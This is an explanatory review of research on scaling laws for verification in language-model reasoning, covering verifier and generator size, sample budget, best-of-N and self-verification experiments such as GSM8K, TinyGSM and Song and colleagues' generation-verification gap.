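# Scaling laws for verification in LLM reasoning: verifier capability, generator capability and sample budget

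## What a scaling law for verification would have to predict

A large language model writes by sampling, so it can solve a problem correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. Developers therefore have a model, called the generator, write many candidate solutions to one problem, and submit one that a verifier judges correct. The verifier is a model or program that judges candidates without seeing the reference answer, and it can be the same model as the generator under a different prompt. The sample budget, N, is the number of candidates the generator writes for each problem. Researchers study how accuracy depends on the generator, verifier and sample budget together, and whether the relationship is regular enough to forecast.

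Developers build most verifiers from a pre-trained language model, the backbone, in one of two ways. A discriminative verifier is trained to read a solution and output a score in a single pass. A generative verifier writes out reasoning about the solution and then gives a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect". This takes more computation per check, but a general-purpose model can do it without special training. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, prompted fifteen such models to act as verifiers.

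### From many candidates to one answer

Best-of-N submits the candidate with the highest verifier score. Rejection sampling draws candidates until the verifier accepts one. Majority vote, also called self-consistency, submits the most frequent final answer among the samples and uses no verifier.

Majority vote requires nothing beyond the samples, so it is the baseline that any verifier has to beat, and it is hard to beat. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) describes a test on AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 128 candidates per question from generators of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Best-of-N with a trained discriminative verifier did slightly worse than majority vote when N was small and far worse when N was large. Hybrid rules that combine votes with verifier scores consistently outperformed majority vote at every generator size.

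Coverage, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, which is the upper limit on the accuracy of selecting one of them. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A generator that succeeds on one attempt in ten reaches 65% coverage with ten samples and more than 99% with fifty. The formula applies to one problem at a time. Zhao and Ren (2026) illustrate this in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* with a generator that always solves half the problems in a set and never solves the rest. Its coverage stays at 50% however many samples it draws, but putting the average p of 0.5 into the formula would give 75% for two samples.

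A perfect verifier would turn all of this coverage into correct submissions. Real verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers and reject correct ones, and the rates of both errors matter.

### Measuring a verifier

Suppose a generator writes 100 solutions to a problem and 40 are correct. The verifier accepts 32 of the 40 correct solutions, a true positive rate of 80%, and 18 of the 60 wrong ones, a false positive rate of 30%. (Some papers instead report the true negative rate, which is one minus the false positive rate, here 70%.) Of the 50 accepted solutions, 32 are correct, and this share, 64%, is the verifier's precision. Picking at random from the accepted solutions rather than from all 100 therefore raises the chance of a correct solution from 40% to 64%. The difference of 24 percentage points is the verification gain, meaning accuracy after filtering minus the generator's accuracy without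 it.

In general, with generator accuracy p, true positive rate t and false positive rate f,

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The same relation is easier to handle as odds. The generator produces correct and wrong solutions at odds of 40 to 60, and the verifier multiplies those odds by t/f, here 80/30, which gives 64 to 36. The verifier affects precision only through this ratio. A verifier that accepts 80% of all solutions, correct or wrong, has a good true positive rate but gives no gain. A very strict one that accepts 8% of correct solutions and 3% of wrong ones reaches the same 64% precision as the verifier in the example, but rejection sampling would need ten times as many draws on average to get an accepted solution.

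Rejection sampling with unlimited draws would submit a correct answer to this problem 64% of the time. With a finite number of draws, N, the verifier might also accept nothing. For a whole benchmark, Zhou and colleagues compute the share of accepted solutions that are correct for each problem, then average over problems. When the verifier rejects every candidate for a problem, they use the generator's unfiltered accuracy instead.

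### When a formula counts as a law

The phrase "scaling law" comes from work on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word of a very large body of text. Its error at this task is the loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted the formula

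loss = E + A/M^α + B/D^β,

where M is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens (word fragments), and E the loss that no amount of scaling removes. They predicted from their fits that the compute behind Gopher, a model of 280 billion parameters, would have done more good in a smaller model with more data. They then trained one, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tests.

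A scaling law in this sense, as opposed to a trend, has a stated functional form, fitted values for its constants, and a record of correct predictions for models outside the fit. Even the loss laws have had trouble meeting this standard. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, 2024) reconstructed part of the Chinchilla data from a published figure, refitted the formula, and obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The original Chinchilla paper had reported 411 for B and 0.28 for β, partly because its fitting procedure had stopped too early. The original constants implied that the best ratio was about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20.

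A good fit to existing data also does not guarantee good extrapolation. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, found that the Chinchilla formula describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them. Its predictions got worse when they fitted it only to the lower-compute runs, leaving a fifty-fold gap in compute before the highest-compute run to be predicted.

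The standard is demanding but achievable, even for problem-solving ability. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, and registered this forecast before training ended. The forecast excluded the 15 hardest problems. It was accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 fell short of it on the easiest group.

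Success of this kind does not automatically carry over to other tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the rest, performance was noisy, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or got worse with scale. Judging solutions is no exception, so a scaling law for it needs its own evidence. As recently as July 2026, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* that generation had well-established scaling laws but verification still had not seen the same degree of scaling.

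A scaling law for verification could meet the standard by expressing the false positive rate as a function of verifier size and generator size, fitting the constants on small pairs of models, and then correctly predicting the rate for a larger pair. Most controlled experiments that pair verifiers with generators use open models from 2023 to 2025, which are well behind the frontier of December 2026. Even a clean fit to those models would have to be extrapolated to reach the frontier.

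### Three claims behind "verification scales"

People who say that verification scales may have any of these claims in mind:

- The verifier judges more accurately as its backbone grows.
- The verification gain grows.
- The final accuracy of generator and verifier together grows.

They can diverge because the generator usually improves as well. Suppose the verifier from the 100-sample example has a larger successor that accepts 90% of correct solutions and only 20% of wrong ones, which is better on both counts. Each verifier can be paired with the old generator, which is right 40% of the time, or with a new one that is right 80% of the time.

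| | Smaller verifier (accepts 80% of correct, 30% of wrong) | Larger verifier (accepts 90% of correct, 20% of wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Old generator, 40% correct | 64% after filtering, gain of 24 points | 75% after filtering, gain of 35 points |
| New generator, 80% correct | 91% after filtering, gain of 11 points | 95% after filtering, gain of 15 points |

With either generator, the larger verifier gives the larger gain. But when a developer upgrades both models at once, moving from the top left of the table to the bottom right, final accuracy rises from 64% to 95% while the verification gain falls from 24 points to 15. Part of this fall is arithmetic, since a generator that is already right 80% of the time leaves only 20 points to gain. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by dividing the gain by the room left for improvement. This measure, the relative gap,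 rises from 40% to 74%, so whether the gain grows can depend on how it is measured.

The table also favors the larger verifier, because it assumes that the new generator's mistakes are as easy to spot as the old one's. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers catch stronger generators' errors less often. If the larger verifier accepted 60% of the new generator's wrong solutions instead of 20%, accuracy after filtering would be 86% and the gain only 6 points. Because a verifier's error rates depend on which generator produced the solutions, it has no single accuracy to plot against its size. A scaling law that leaves out the generator is likely to fail when the generator changes.

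*Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports something like this pattern on multiple-choice legal questions. Moving from a verifier of 8 billion parameters to one of 70 billion consistently improved results, but the gains from verification shrank markedly as the generator became more powerful. With the stronger generators, a simple majority vote often remained competitive.

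Final accuracy alone reveals little about verification. In the example, it would rise from 40% to 80% even if the verifier chose at random. Kwok and colleagues use "verification scaling" more loosely, mostly to mean more effort per check from an unchanged model, such as finer scores or repeated evaluations. That concerns how much compute is used, not how capable the backbone is.

### Is checking easier than solving?

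The hope that verifiers can keep up with generators rests on the old observation that many solutions are easier to check than to find. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. A Sudoku puzzle may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025) collects such cases, including BrowseComp, a benchmark of obscure questions whose answers may lie hundreds of web pages deep but are often quick to confirm. Consistent with this, *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) reports that adding a verifier raised accuracy on BrowseComp faster than giving the searching model more computation.

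Whether checking an answer is easier than producing it depends on the task, and for many tasks it isn't. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is about as much work as adding them, and that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Even when checking is easier, a model may not benefit. When Song and colleagues had models check their own solutions to small Sudoku puzzles, only the largest, with around 70 billion parameters, improved substantially.

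Factual recall gives the clearest reason to doubt that larger models gain more from checking their own answers. A model that does not know a country's capital has nothing to check a proposed answer against. Song and colleagues tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 3,610 factual questions, with each model judging its own answers. The verification gain stayed below one percentage point at every size.

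*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) complicates that result. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts and tracked how well the models could produce and recognise them. Recognition consistently came first, and the gap tended to close with more training. They found a similar pattern in commercial models. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time, but it accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of checking, because a guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but almost never on a score. Davidson and colleagues also made their false answers by altering the true scores, whereas the models in the earlier experiment had to catch their own mistakes. A model that has learned a falsehood will probably both give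 it as an answer and accept it when checking. This difference may explain much of the disagreement between the results, and it suggests that being able to recognise a fact is not enough for a model to filter its own output.

### What forecasters stand to learn

Anyone projecting AI progress has to estimate how much extra inference compute, the computation used to run a model, can add to what training has achieved. Coverage alone, the share of tasks with at least one successful attempt, gives an optimistic estimate. Kwok and colleagues pooled the attempts of all the systems on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents, and found at least one success on 98.9% of tasks. When they used their own verifier to select attempts, the success rate was 86.5%. The two figures may come from different pools of attempts, so the difference of about 12 points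 is only a rough measure of what better selection could add. But a forecaster who expects verifiers to improve predictably can count on the next generation of models to recover much of it, while one who expects verifiers to level off should expect less from additional samples.

Wei proposes a "verifier's law", under which AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. The law has no fitted constants, and it does not predict how well a model can judge work that has no easy and reliable test.

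In self-training, a model writes solutions, filters them by its own verdicts and trains on those that remain, so verification affects the next model as well as the next answer. If the training step reproduces the filtered solutions faithfully, one round improves the model by about the verification gain, and a model that cannot tell its good solutions from its bad ones does not improve. In Song and colleagues' experiments on grade-school mathematics, the gain fell to almost nothing within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in models of 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

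## Changing the size of the verifier: experiments from 2021 to 2026

The most direct way to test whether larger verifiers judge better is to keep the generator fixed and vary the verifier's size. Researchers have run such experiments since 2021, usually with two to four verifier sizes. The larger verifier nearly always does better, but its advantage ranges from under one percentage point to more than twenty. Two early experiments gave conflicting results on whether extra parameters help more in the verifier or in the generator.

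### GPT-3 verifiers for school mathematics

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, popularized best-of-N with a trained verifier. They worked at OpenAI with models from the GPT-3 family, and they compiled GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school-level word problems that each take two to eight steps of arithmetic. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a generator on the 7,500 training problems for two epochs, or passes through the data. With more epochs its samples become too alike, and its coverage with 100 attempts falls.
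2. Have the generator write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each solution by its final answer alone. A solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning still counts as correct.
3. Train a second model, the verifier, on these labels for one epoch.

Cobbe and colleagues then tested the generator and verifier together by best-of-N, with 100 new solutions to each of 1,000 test problems. By default, the verifier produced a score after every token. Verifiers trained this way learned more slowly at first but eventually outperformed those that scored only the finished solution, which soon overfitted. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that scoring every token pushes a verifier to follow the reasoning instead of memorizing correct answers.

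A 6-billion-parameter (6B) generator with a 6B verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175B generator that answered each problem once. Cobbe and colleagues equated this benefit with a thirtyfold increase in model size. However, writing and scoring 100 solutions with 6B models takes roughly seven times as much computation as writing one solution with a 175B model.

The benefit also depended on the amount of training data. With few training problems, verification did not help. The 175B verifiers needed fewer problems than the 6B verifiers before they beat plain fine-tuning, which suggests that larger verifiers learn more from the same labels. This evidence is thin, because each verifier worked with a generator of its own size and the 175B results come from a single training run, while the other results are averages of three runs.

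Cobbe and colleagues then varied the two sizes separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and verification remained effective even when the verifier was far smaller than the generator. They inferred that the verifier may often rely on coarse heuristics instead of checking each solution thoroughly. If so, a larger verifier would improve results only slightly.

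### TinyGSM and the opposite result

Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (*TinyGSM*, 2023) found the reverse with much smaller models. They had GPT-3.5 write 12.3 million problems in the style of GSM8K, each with a Python solution. They fine-tuned generators of 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters on this data and trained verifiers of the same three sizes. They again used best-of-N, with 48 candidates per test problem. The table gives the share of GSM8K test problems that each generator-verifier pair solved, and its first row gives the generators' accuracy on a single attempt.

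| | 125M generator | 350M generator | 1.3B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier, one attempt | 63.1% | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| 125M verifier | 68.9% | 68.8% | 71.7% |
| 350M verifier | 67.3% | 71.3% | 78.3% |
| 1.3B verifier | 76.1% | 79.2% | 81.5% |

The smallest generator with the largest verifier solved 76.1%, while the largest generator with the smallest verifier solved 71.7%. Liu and colleagues concluded that, for a fixed total number of parameters, it may be better to enlarge the verifier than the generator. The rest of the table supports this less strongly. Going from the smallest to the largest verifier adds 9.1 points on average, compared with 6.4 for the generator. With the 350M verifier, however, the larger generator adds 11 points, more than the larger verifier adds anywhere in the table.

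The 1.3B verifier improved on a single attempt by 13.0, 13.3 and 13.3 points for the three generators, so its gain hardly depended on the generator. The 125M verifier added only 3 to 6 points. The 1.3B verifier's gain may vary more across a wider range of generators, since these three were only five points apart.

Each cell is a single figure without an error bar. With about a thousand test problems, chance gives each figure a standard error of about 1.4 points, before any variation between training runs. The 4.4-point difference between the two lopsided pairs is therefore probably real, but some smaller differences may not be, including the drop from 68.9% to 67.3% when the 125M generator got a larger verifier. On SVAMP, a second set of 1,000 word problems, the lopsided pairs were only 1.9 points apart (74.1% against 72.2%), and the 350M generator with the 1.3B verifier did better than the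 largest pair and all the others.

### Why the two experiments may disagree

Liu and colleagues trained all their generators on the same GPT-3.5 solutions, and a tenfold increase in parameters raised single-attempt accuracy by only 5 points. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K with fine-tuning alone. Their 6B GPT-3 model solved about 21%, so this trend implies a gain of nearly 10 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, about twice what Liu and colleagues found.

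The small TinyGSM generators also gave a verifier more correct solutions to choose from. An early version of the 350M generator solved 82.5% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts. When coverage is that high, most of the remaining failures occur because the verifier selects a wrong solution when a correct one is available, and a better verifier can fix them.

The solutions also took different forms. The GPT-3 models wrote English text that ended in a number, using a calculator to help with arithmetic. The TinyGSM models wrote programs, which a Python interpreter ran to get the answer. This difference might affect how large a verifier needs to be, though neither experiment tested that. A small verifier might reject a text solution because the final number looks implausible, such as 2.5 people. A program does not show its result until it runs, so the verifier may have to follow the logic,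 which would favor a larger model.

The verifiers' training data also differed. Cobbe and colleagues collected solutions from a generator that had already trained on the same problems, so its mistakes on them may not have resembled its mistakes on new ones. The TinyGSM generators had seen only synthetic variants of those problems. Liu and colleagues also drew solutions from three stages of the generator's training and at two levels of randomness. Using several stages instead of one raised the accuracy of the largest generator-verifier pair from 78.9% to 81.5%. More varied errors could give a large verifier more to learn. The number of solutions is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies' results, since Liu and colleagues used 48 per problem and Cobbe and colleagues used 100.

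Finally, the size ranges do not overlap, since the GPT-3 models had 3B to 175B parameters and the largest TinyGSM model had 1.3B. Both results could lie on one curve if verifiers improve quickly up to a few billion parameters and slowly after that. Because the experiments differ in all these respects, we cannot tell from them which difference matters most. The difference between the generators is the best-supported explanation, because it appears in their measured accuracies.

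### Generative verifiers and the length of their reasoning

Both early experiments used discriminative verifiers. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tuned Google's Gemma models as generative verifiers, which write out a check of a solution and then answer "Yes" or "No". A solution's score was the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 separately written checks. With candidates from a fixed generator, Gemini 1.0 Pro, a 9B verifier raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%.

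In one of their examples, a problem gave the price of two streaming services as $10 each, and the solution did not account for the word "each". A discriminative verifier scored this solution 0.999, while the generative verifier worked out the correct price in its written check and scored it 0.0015.

Zhang and colleagues also reported that generative verifiers gained more from a larger backbone than discriminative ones. This may be because larger models reason better and a single-pass score leaves much of that ability unused. The result comes from 2024 Gemma models, which are now mainly of historical interest, but newer work on code suggests the same pattern.

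Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, trained verifiers with 1.5B, 7B and 14B parameters to judge programs without running them. Given a programming problem and two to five candidate programs, each verifier had to pick the only one that passed all the tests. Random guessing succeeds 32% of the time. Training used reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct picks and the same number of steps for every size. Venkatkrishna and colleagues also varied how much reasoning a verifier could write during training. The table gives average accuracy over four test sets.

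| Reasoning allowed in training | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 14B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanations | 35.4% | 50.1% | 54.3% |
| Long reasoning, up to 4,000 tokens | 37.8% | 51.3% | 62.7% |
| Long reasoning, up to 8,000 tokens | 42.6% | 56.8% | 68.9% |
| Long reasoning, up to 16,000 tokens | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% |

Accuracy rises with size in every row, but by very different amounts. Doubling the verifier from 7B to 14B adds 4 points with short explanations and more than 15 with the longest reasoning. Read the other way, raising the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens adds nearly 12 points for the 14B verifier and less than 2 for the 1.5B one. (The verifiers with short explanations started from a different version of the same model family, so the first row is not perfectly comparable with the others.)

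The training method also changed the effect of size. When the verifiers learned from a fixed collection of earlier answers instead of their own fresh attempts, the 14B model reached 74%, while the 1.5B model fell to 21%, well below chance, and gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time. Much of this gap arose because the small model often failed to finish its answer, so comparing sizes under this method alone would overstate the benefit of scale.

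Larger verifiers helped less when errors were subtle. On the test set most like the training data, where the wrong programs passed fewer than half of the tests, the best verifiers scored 50%, 75% and 88%, from smallest to largest. When the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of the tests, the scores were 41%, 53% and 67%. Programs from stronger generators had a much smaller effect as long as their errors stayed obvious, and lowered the 14B verifier's score by only about 4 points. Stronger generators may therefore be hard to check mainly because their wrong programs are closer to correct ones.

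A more realistic test used 1,055 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. For each problem, the verifiers chose among 16 solutions from one 7B generator. Random choice would have solved 15.6% of the problems and perfect selection 26.2%. The best verifier of each size reached 19.9%, 22.8% and 24.8%, or about 41%, 68% and 87% of the possible improvement over random choice.

The 95% confidence intervals on these scores are about 2.5 points either way, so the intervals for neighboring sizes overlap. Because all 21 verifiers in the study chose from the same candidates, Venkatkrishna and colleagues could also use McNemar's test, which uses only the problems where one verifier succeeded and the other failed. They found significant differences at the 5% level between 37 pairs of verifiers. The intervals in the main experiment are narrower, at about half a point. They account for the choice of test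 problems but not for variation between training runs, because the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the training with other random seeds.

### More parameters or better training data

Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, trained their verifiers more than once. Their generator received geometry problems with a written list of the given facts and produced 16 solutions to each. The verifier scored each solution in a single pass, and the scores weighted a vote over the final answers. On 184 hard problems, at least one of the 16 solutions had the correct answer 79% of the time.

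| Method of selection | Accuracy on 184 hard problems |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, no verifier | 42.9% |
| 7B verifier trained only on easier problems | 46.2% |
| 32B verifier without special training | 47.3% |
| 7B verifier trained on easy and hard problems (mean of three runs) | 53.4% |
| 32B verifier trained on easy and hard problems (mean of two runs) | 57.6% |

Replacing the 7B verifier with the 32B one added 4.2 points, or about eight problems. Both runs of the 32B verifier beat all three runs of the 7B one, but none of these six comparisons was statistically significant on its own. Yue and Qu planned a third run of the 32B verifier but did not complete it. The 7B verifier is also based on Qwen2.5 and the 32B on the newer Qwen3, so some of the difference may be due to a better backbone rather than a bigger one.

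Yue and Qu attribute 10 to 11 points to training data from the same domain for either size of verifier. This matches the 32B verifier's rise from 47.3% to 57.6%, but for the 7B verifier it matches the gain over majority vote, which measures the value of having a trained verifier at all. Adding hard problems to an existing 7B verifier's training data gained about 7 points, still more than the fourfold increase in size did. The trained 7B verifier also beat the untrained 32B one by 6 points.

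These results do little to settle the old disagreement about whether to put extra parameters in the generator or the verifier. In a separate comparison on the same 184 problems, replacing a 7B generator with a 14B one while keeping the same verifier added 2.6 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 5.6). Given that interval and the generators' different training, the gain from a bigger generator could be smaller or larger than the gain from a bigger verifier.

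The smallest effects of verifier size come from *LongR* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses the word "verifier" in a different sense. Yu and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long documents and rewarded them for quoting useful passages. Their verifier was a frozen model that measured how much easier a quoted passage was to predict given the question and the document. It did not check whether answers were correct, and it was used only during training.

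Yu and colleagues tried frozen verifiers of 1.7B, 4B and 32B parameters. An 8B model trained with rewards from these verifiers scored 34.6%, 36.2% and 36.8% respectively on LongBench v2, a test of 503 questions, compared with 32.8% when the reward depended only on format and the final answer. A 4B model scored 35.1%, 35.4% and 36.1%, compared with 30.4%. Yu and colleagues concluded that a 4B verifier provides most of the benefit, and the scores support this, but even the 1.7B verifier produced almost half of the 32B verifier's gain for the 8B model and more than four-fifths for the 4B model. The scores are averages of four evaluation runs, but on 503 questions a difference of half a point amounts to two or three answers.

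### An ordering or a curve

In these experiments, larger verifiers usually do better than smaller ones with the same backbone family, training method and task, and the few exceptions are within the range of chance. The results are enough to advise a developer to use the larger of two verifiers when cost is no concern, but not to forecast how much better a still larger one would be.

Most of these studies test too few verifier sizes to fit a scaling curve and check it. The loss formula for pre-training has three constants for the effect of model size alone: a floor, a coefficient and an exponent. A formula with three constants can usually fit three points exactly, so a study with only three sizes has no measurement left to test it.

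If the code verifiers' accuracy rose by the same amount with each doubling in size, the 1.5B and 7B results would predict 74% for the 14B verifier with the longest reasoning and 57% with short explanations. It reached 80.5% and 54%. The predictions for the two intermediate lengths are 5 to 6 points too low. These errors go in both directions and are much larger than the reported confidence intervals. Another formula might do better, but it would need different constants for each length of reasoning, and testing it would require a fourth verifier size.

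Accuracy also cannot keep rising at the same rate, because the generator's coverage caps it. On LiveCodeBench, the 14B verifier was already within 1.4 points of perfect selection, which itself fails whenever none of the 16 samples is correct. A larger verifier could therefore add at most 1.4 points, which could make it look as if verification had stopped scaling. Measuring the verifier's error rate on a fixed set of solutions avoids this problem, but most of these studies report only final accuracy.

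Parameter count may be the wrong measure of a verifier. Venkatkrishna and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Olmo3, an open model from another family. With the longest reasoning, the 7B Olmo3 verifier averaged 76%, compared with 65% for the 7B verifier in the main experiment. Changing the family added 11 points at the same size, while doubling the size within the original family added 15. All the trained verifiers since 2023 had at most 32B parameters, and a forecast for frontier verifiers would have to account for differences in training data and method as well as size. Pre-training compute captures at least part of that difference, because it grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training data.

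## Self-verification and pre-training compute: the study by Song and colleagues

Song and colleagues compared models by pre-training compute instead of parameter count, and asked whether stronger models gain more from checking their own solutions. Their study, posted in December 2024 and presented at ICLR in 2025, is the nearest thing to a proposed scaling law for verification. When a model reasoned about each solution before scoring it, the relative gap, which is the gain divided by the room for improvement, rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. The gain in percentage points did not follow this pattern. It stayed fairly steady, and much of the trend in the relative gap comes from the shrinking room for improvement.

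### The gain and the relative gap

Song and colleagues call the verification gain the "generation-verification gap". Suppose a generator solves problem x with probability p, and a share q of the solutions that the verifier accepts for that problem is correct. Then

gap = average over problems of (q − p),

relative gap = average over problems of (q − p) / (1 − p).

The definitions fit any pairing of generator and verifier, but in most of the experiments one model plays both roles.

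Song and colleagues illustrate the first formula with a problem about a babysitter who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. A generator writes five solutions, and three reach the right answer of $10. The verifier accepts two of these three, along with a wrong solution that adds an imaginary $2 bonus. Accuracy rises from 60% for all five solutions to 66.7% for the accepted ones, a gap of 6.7 points. The largest possible gain was 40 points, so the relative gap is about 17%.

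A very accurate generator leaves less room for improvement and probably makes only subtle errors, so even a small gain might reflect a very good verifier.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the same name for a different quantity, the difference between the generator's coverage and the accuracy achieved with a verifier. A better verifier narrows this gap but widens Song and colleagues' gap.

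### How the models checked their own work

Song and colleagues tested base models, which are pre-trained but not yet trained to follow instructions, to keep the effects of that later training out of the comparison. On GSM8K they tested 21 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. They also used MATH, a set of 5,000 harder competition problems.

Each model wrote 128 solutions to every problem and checked each solution once, using one of three methods:

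- **Multiple choice.** The model reads a solution and labels it "Correct" or "Incorrect" without any reasoning. Its probability for "Correct" serves as the score, and the filter keeps, for example, the top fifth of solutions to each problem.
- **Reasoned score.** The model writes a justification of up to 50 words and then a score from 1 to 10. The filter keeps solutions that score at least 8. In a variant, the model gives a verdict of correct or incorrect instead of a score.
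- **Tournament.** The model compares solutions in pairs and the winners advance, so each round halves the field.

Multiple choice gave inconsistent results. In the Qwen-1.5 family, it raised the 7B model's accuracy on GSM8K by 7.4 points but lowered the 14B model's by 5.6. Chance in the choice of problems cannot explain this, because the 7B model's gain varied between problems with a standard deviation of about 16 points, which implies a standard error of only 0.4 points over the 1,320 test problems. Reasoned scores were steadier, although the models scored their own answers generously, most often giving a 10.

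The methods also caught different errors. For the 1.5B Qwen-2 model, filtering by multiple choice alone gained 5.3 points and filtering by reasoned scores alone gained 2.8, but keeping only solutions that passed both filters gained 7.7. The 72B model gained just 3.7 points even with three filters combined. The choice of method can therefore affect the gain more than a large difference in model size does.

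### A steady gain and a shrinking remainder

With reasoned scores, Song and colleagues found that the relative gap grew with pre-training compute. They conjecture that

relative gap = a + b × log(compute),

with a slope b that differs between model families. The pattern largely survived when they made the models' sampling more or less random. They saw no comparable trend in the absolute gain.

The Qwen-1.5 family has the most model sizes and shows the difference most clearly. The table gives its results on GSM8K with reasoned scores and a threshold of 8. The fourth column divides the average gain by the average room for improvement, and the last column gives the relative gap that Song and colleagues reported.

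| Model size | Accuracy before filtering | Gain in points | Gain divided by room left | Reported relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3% | −0.01 | 0.0% | −0.1% |
| 1.8B | 32.8% | 0.95 | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| 4B | 50.2% | 2.14 | 4.3% | 6.9% |
| 7B | 53.2% | 1.84 | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| 14B | 63.9% | 1.69 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 32B | 70.3% | 1.84 | 6.2% | 8.4% |
| 72B | 74.6% | 2.47 | 9.7% | 15.0% |

From 4B to 72B, the gain stays near 2 points while the room for improvement falls from 49.8 points to 25.5. The fall in room would alone have nearly doubled the ratio of gain to room, while the larger gain would alone have raised it by only 15%. On a logarithmic scale, the fall in room accounts for about four-fifths of the ratio's increase. Between 4B and 32B it accounts for the whole increase, because the gain fell. Growth in the gain is the main cause of the increase only among the smallest models,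 from 0.5B to 4B.

The last two columns differ because Song and colleagues calculated the ratio for each problem before averaging. Suppose filtering raises accuracy from 95% to 97% on one problem and from 10% to 12% on another. The ratios are 40% and 2%, which average 21%. Dividing the average gain of 2 points by the average room for improvement of 47.5 points gives only 4%. The reported relative gap therefore gives great weight to problems that the generator already solves nearly every time, and a stronger generator has more of them. The two measures can also have opposite signs. With a threshold of 9, the 7B model gained 0.7 points but had a relative gap of −0.35%, presumably because filtering lowered accuracy on problems that the model almost always solved.

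None of this makes the trend meaningless, because a steady gain is harder to achieve when fewer errors remain. If r is the verifier's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate, the relative gap on a problem is

p(r − 1) / (1 + p(r − 1)).

For any r above 1, the relative gap rises with p. It would therefore grow as the generator improved, even if the verifier never got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the gain in percentage points would eventually shrink.

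Applying this to the table as if all problems were equally hard gives an r of roughly 1.09 for the 4B and 32B models and 1.14 for the 72B model. If r had stayed at 1.09, the 72B model would have gained 1.6 points instead of 2.5, and its gain divided by the room left would have been 6.2% instead of 9.7%. By this estimate, the models did get better at separating correct from wrong solutions, but above 4B all of the improvement appears between 32B and 72B, so it rests on a single model.

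### Changing the generator and the verifier separately

When models check their own work, a larger model is a better verifier, but the errors in its solutions may also be harder to find. To separate the two effects, Song and colleagues paired every generator with every verifier in the Qwen-2 family. The table shows the gain on GSM8K, in percentage points, with reasoned scores.

| | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
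|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B generator | 0.64 | 2.36 | 5.06 | 21.60 |
| 1.5B generator | 0.10 | 2.78 | 3.79 | 15.14 |
| 7B generator | −1.35 | 1.55 | 1.97 | 5.30 |
| 72B generator | −3.09 | 0.67 | 1.04 | 2.28 |

They made four such grids, covering the Qwen-2 and Llama-2 families with both multiple choice and reasoned scores. In 13 of the 14 rows, the gain rose with every step up in verifier size. Song and colleagues also concluded that the gain falls as the generator grows, but this pattern is less regular. The gain fell at every step in only 7 of the 14 columns, although the largest generator had the smallest gain in 12 of the 14.

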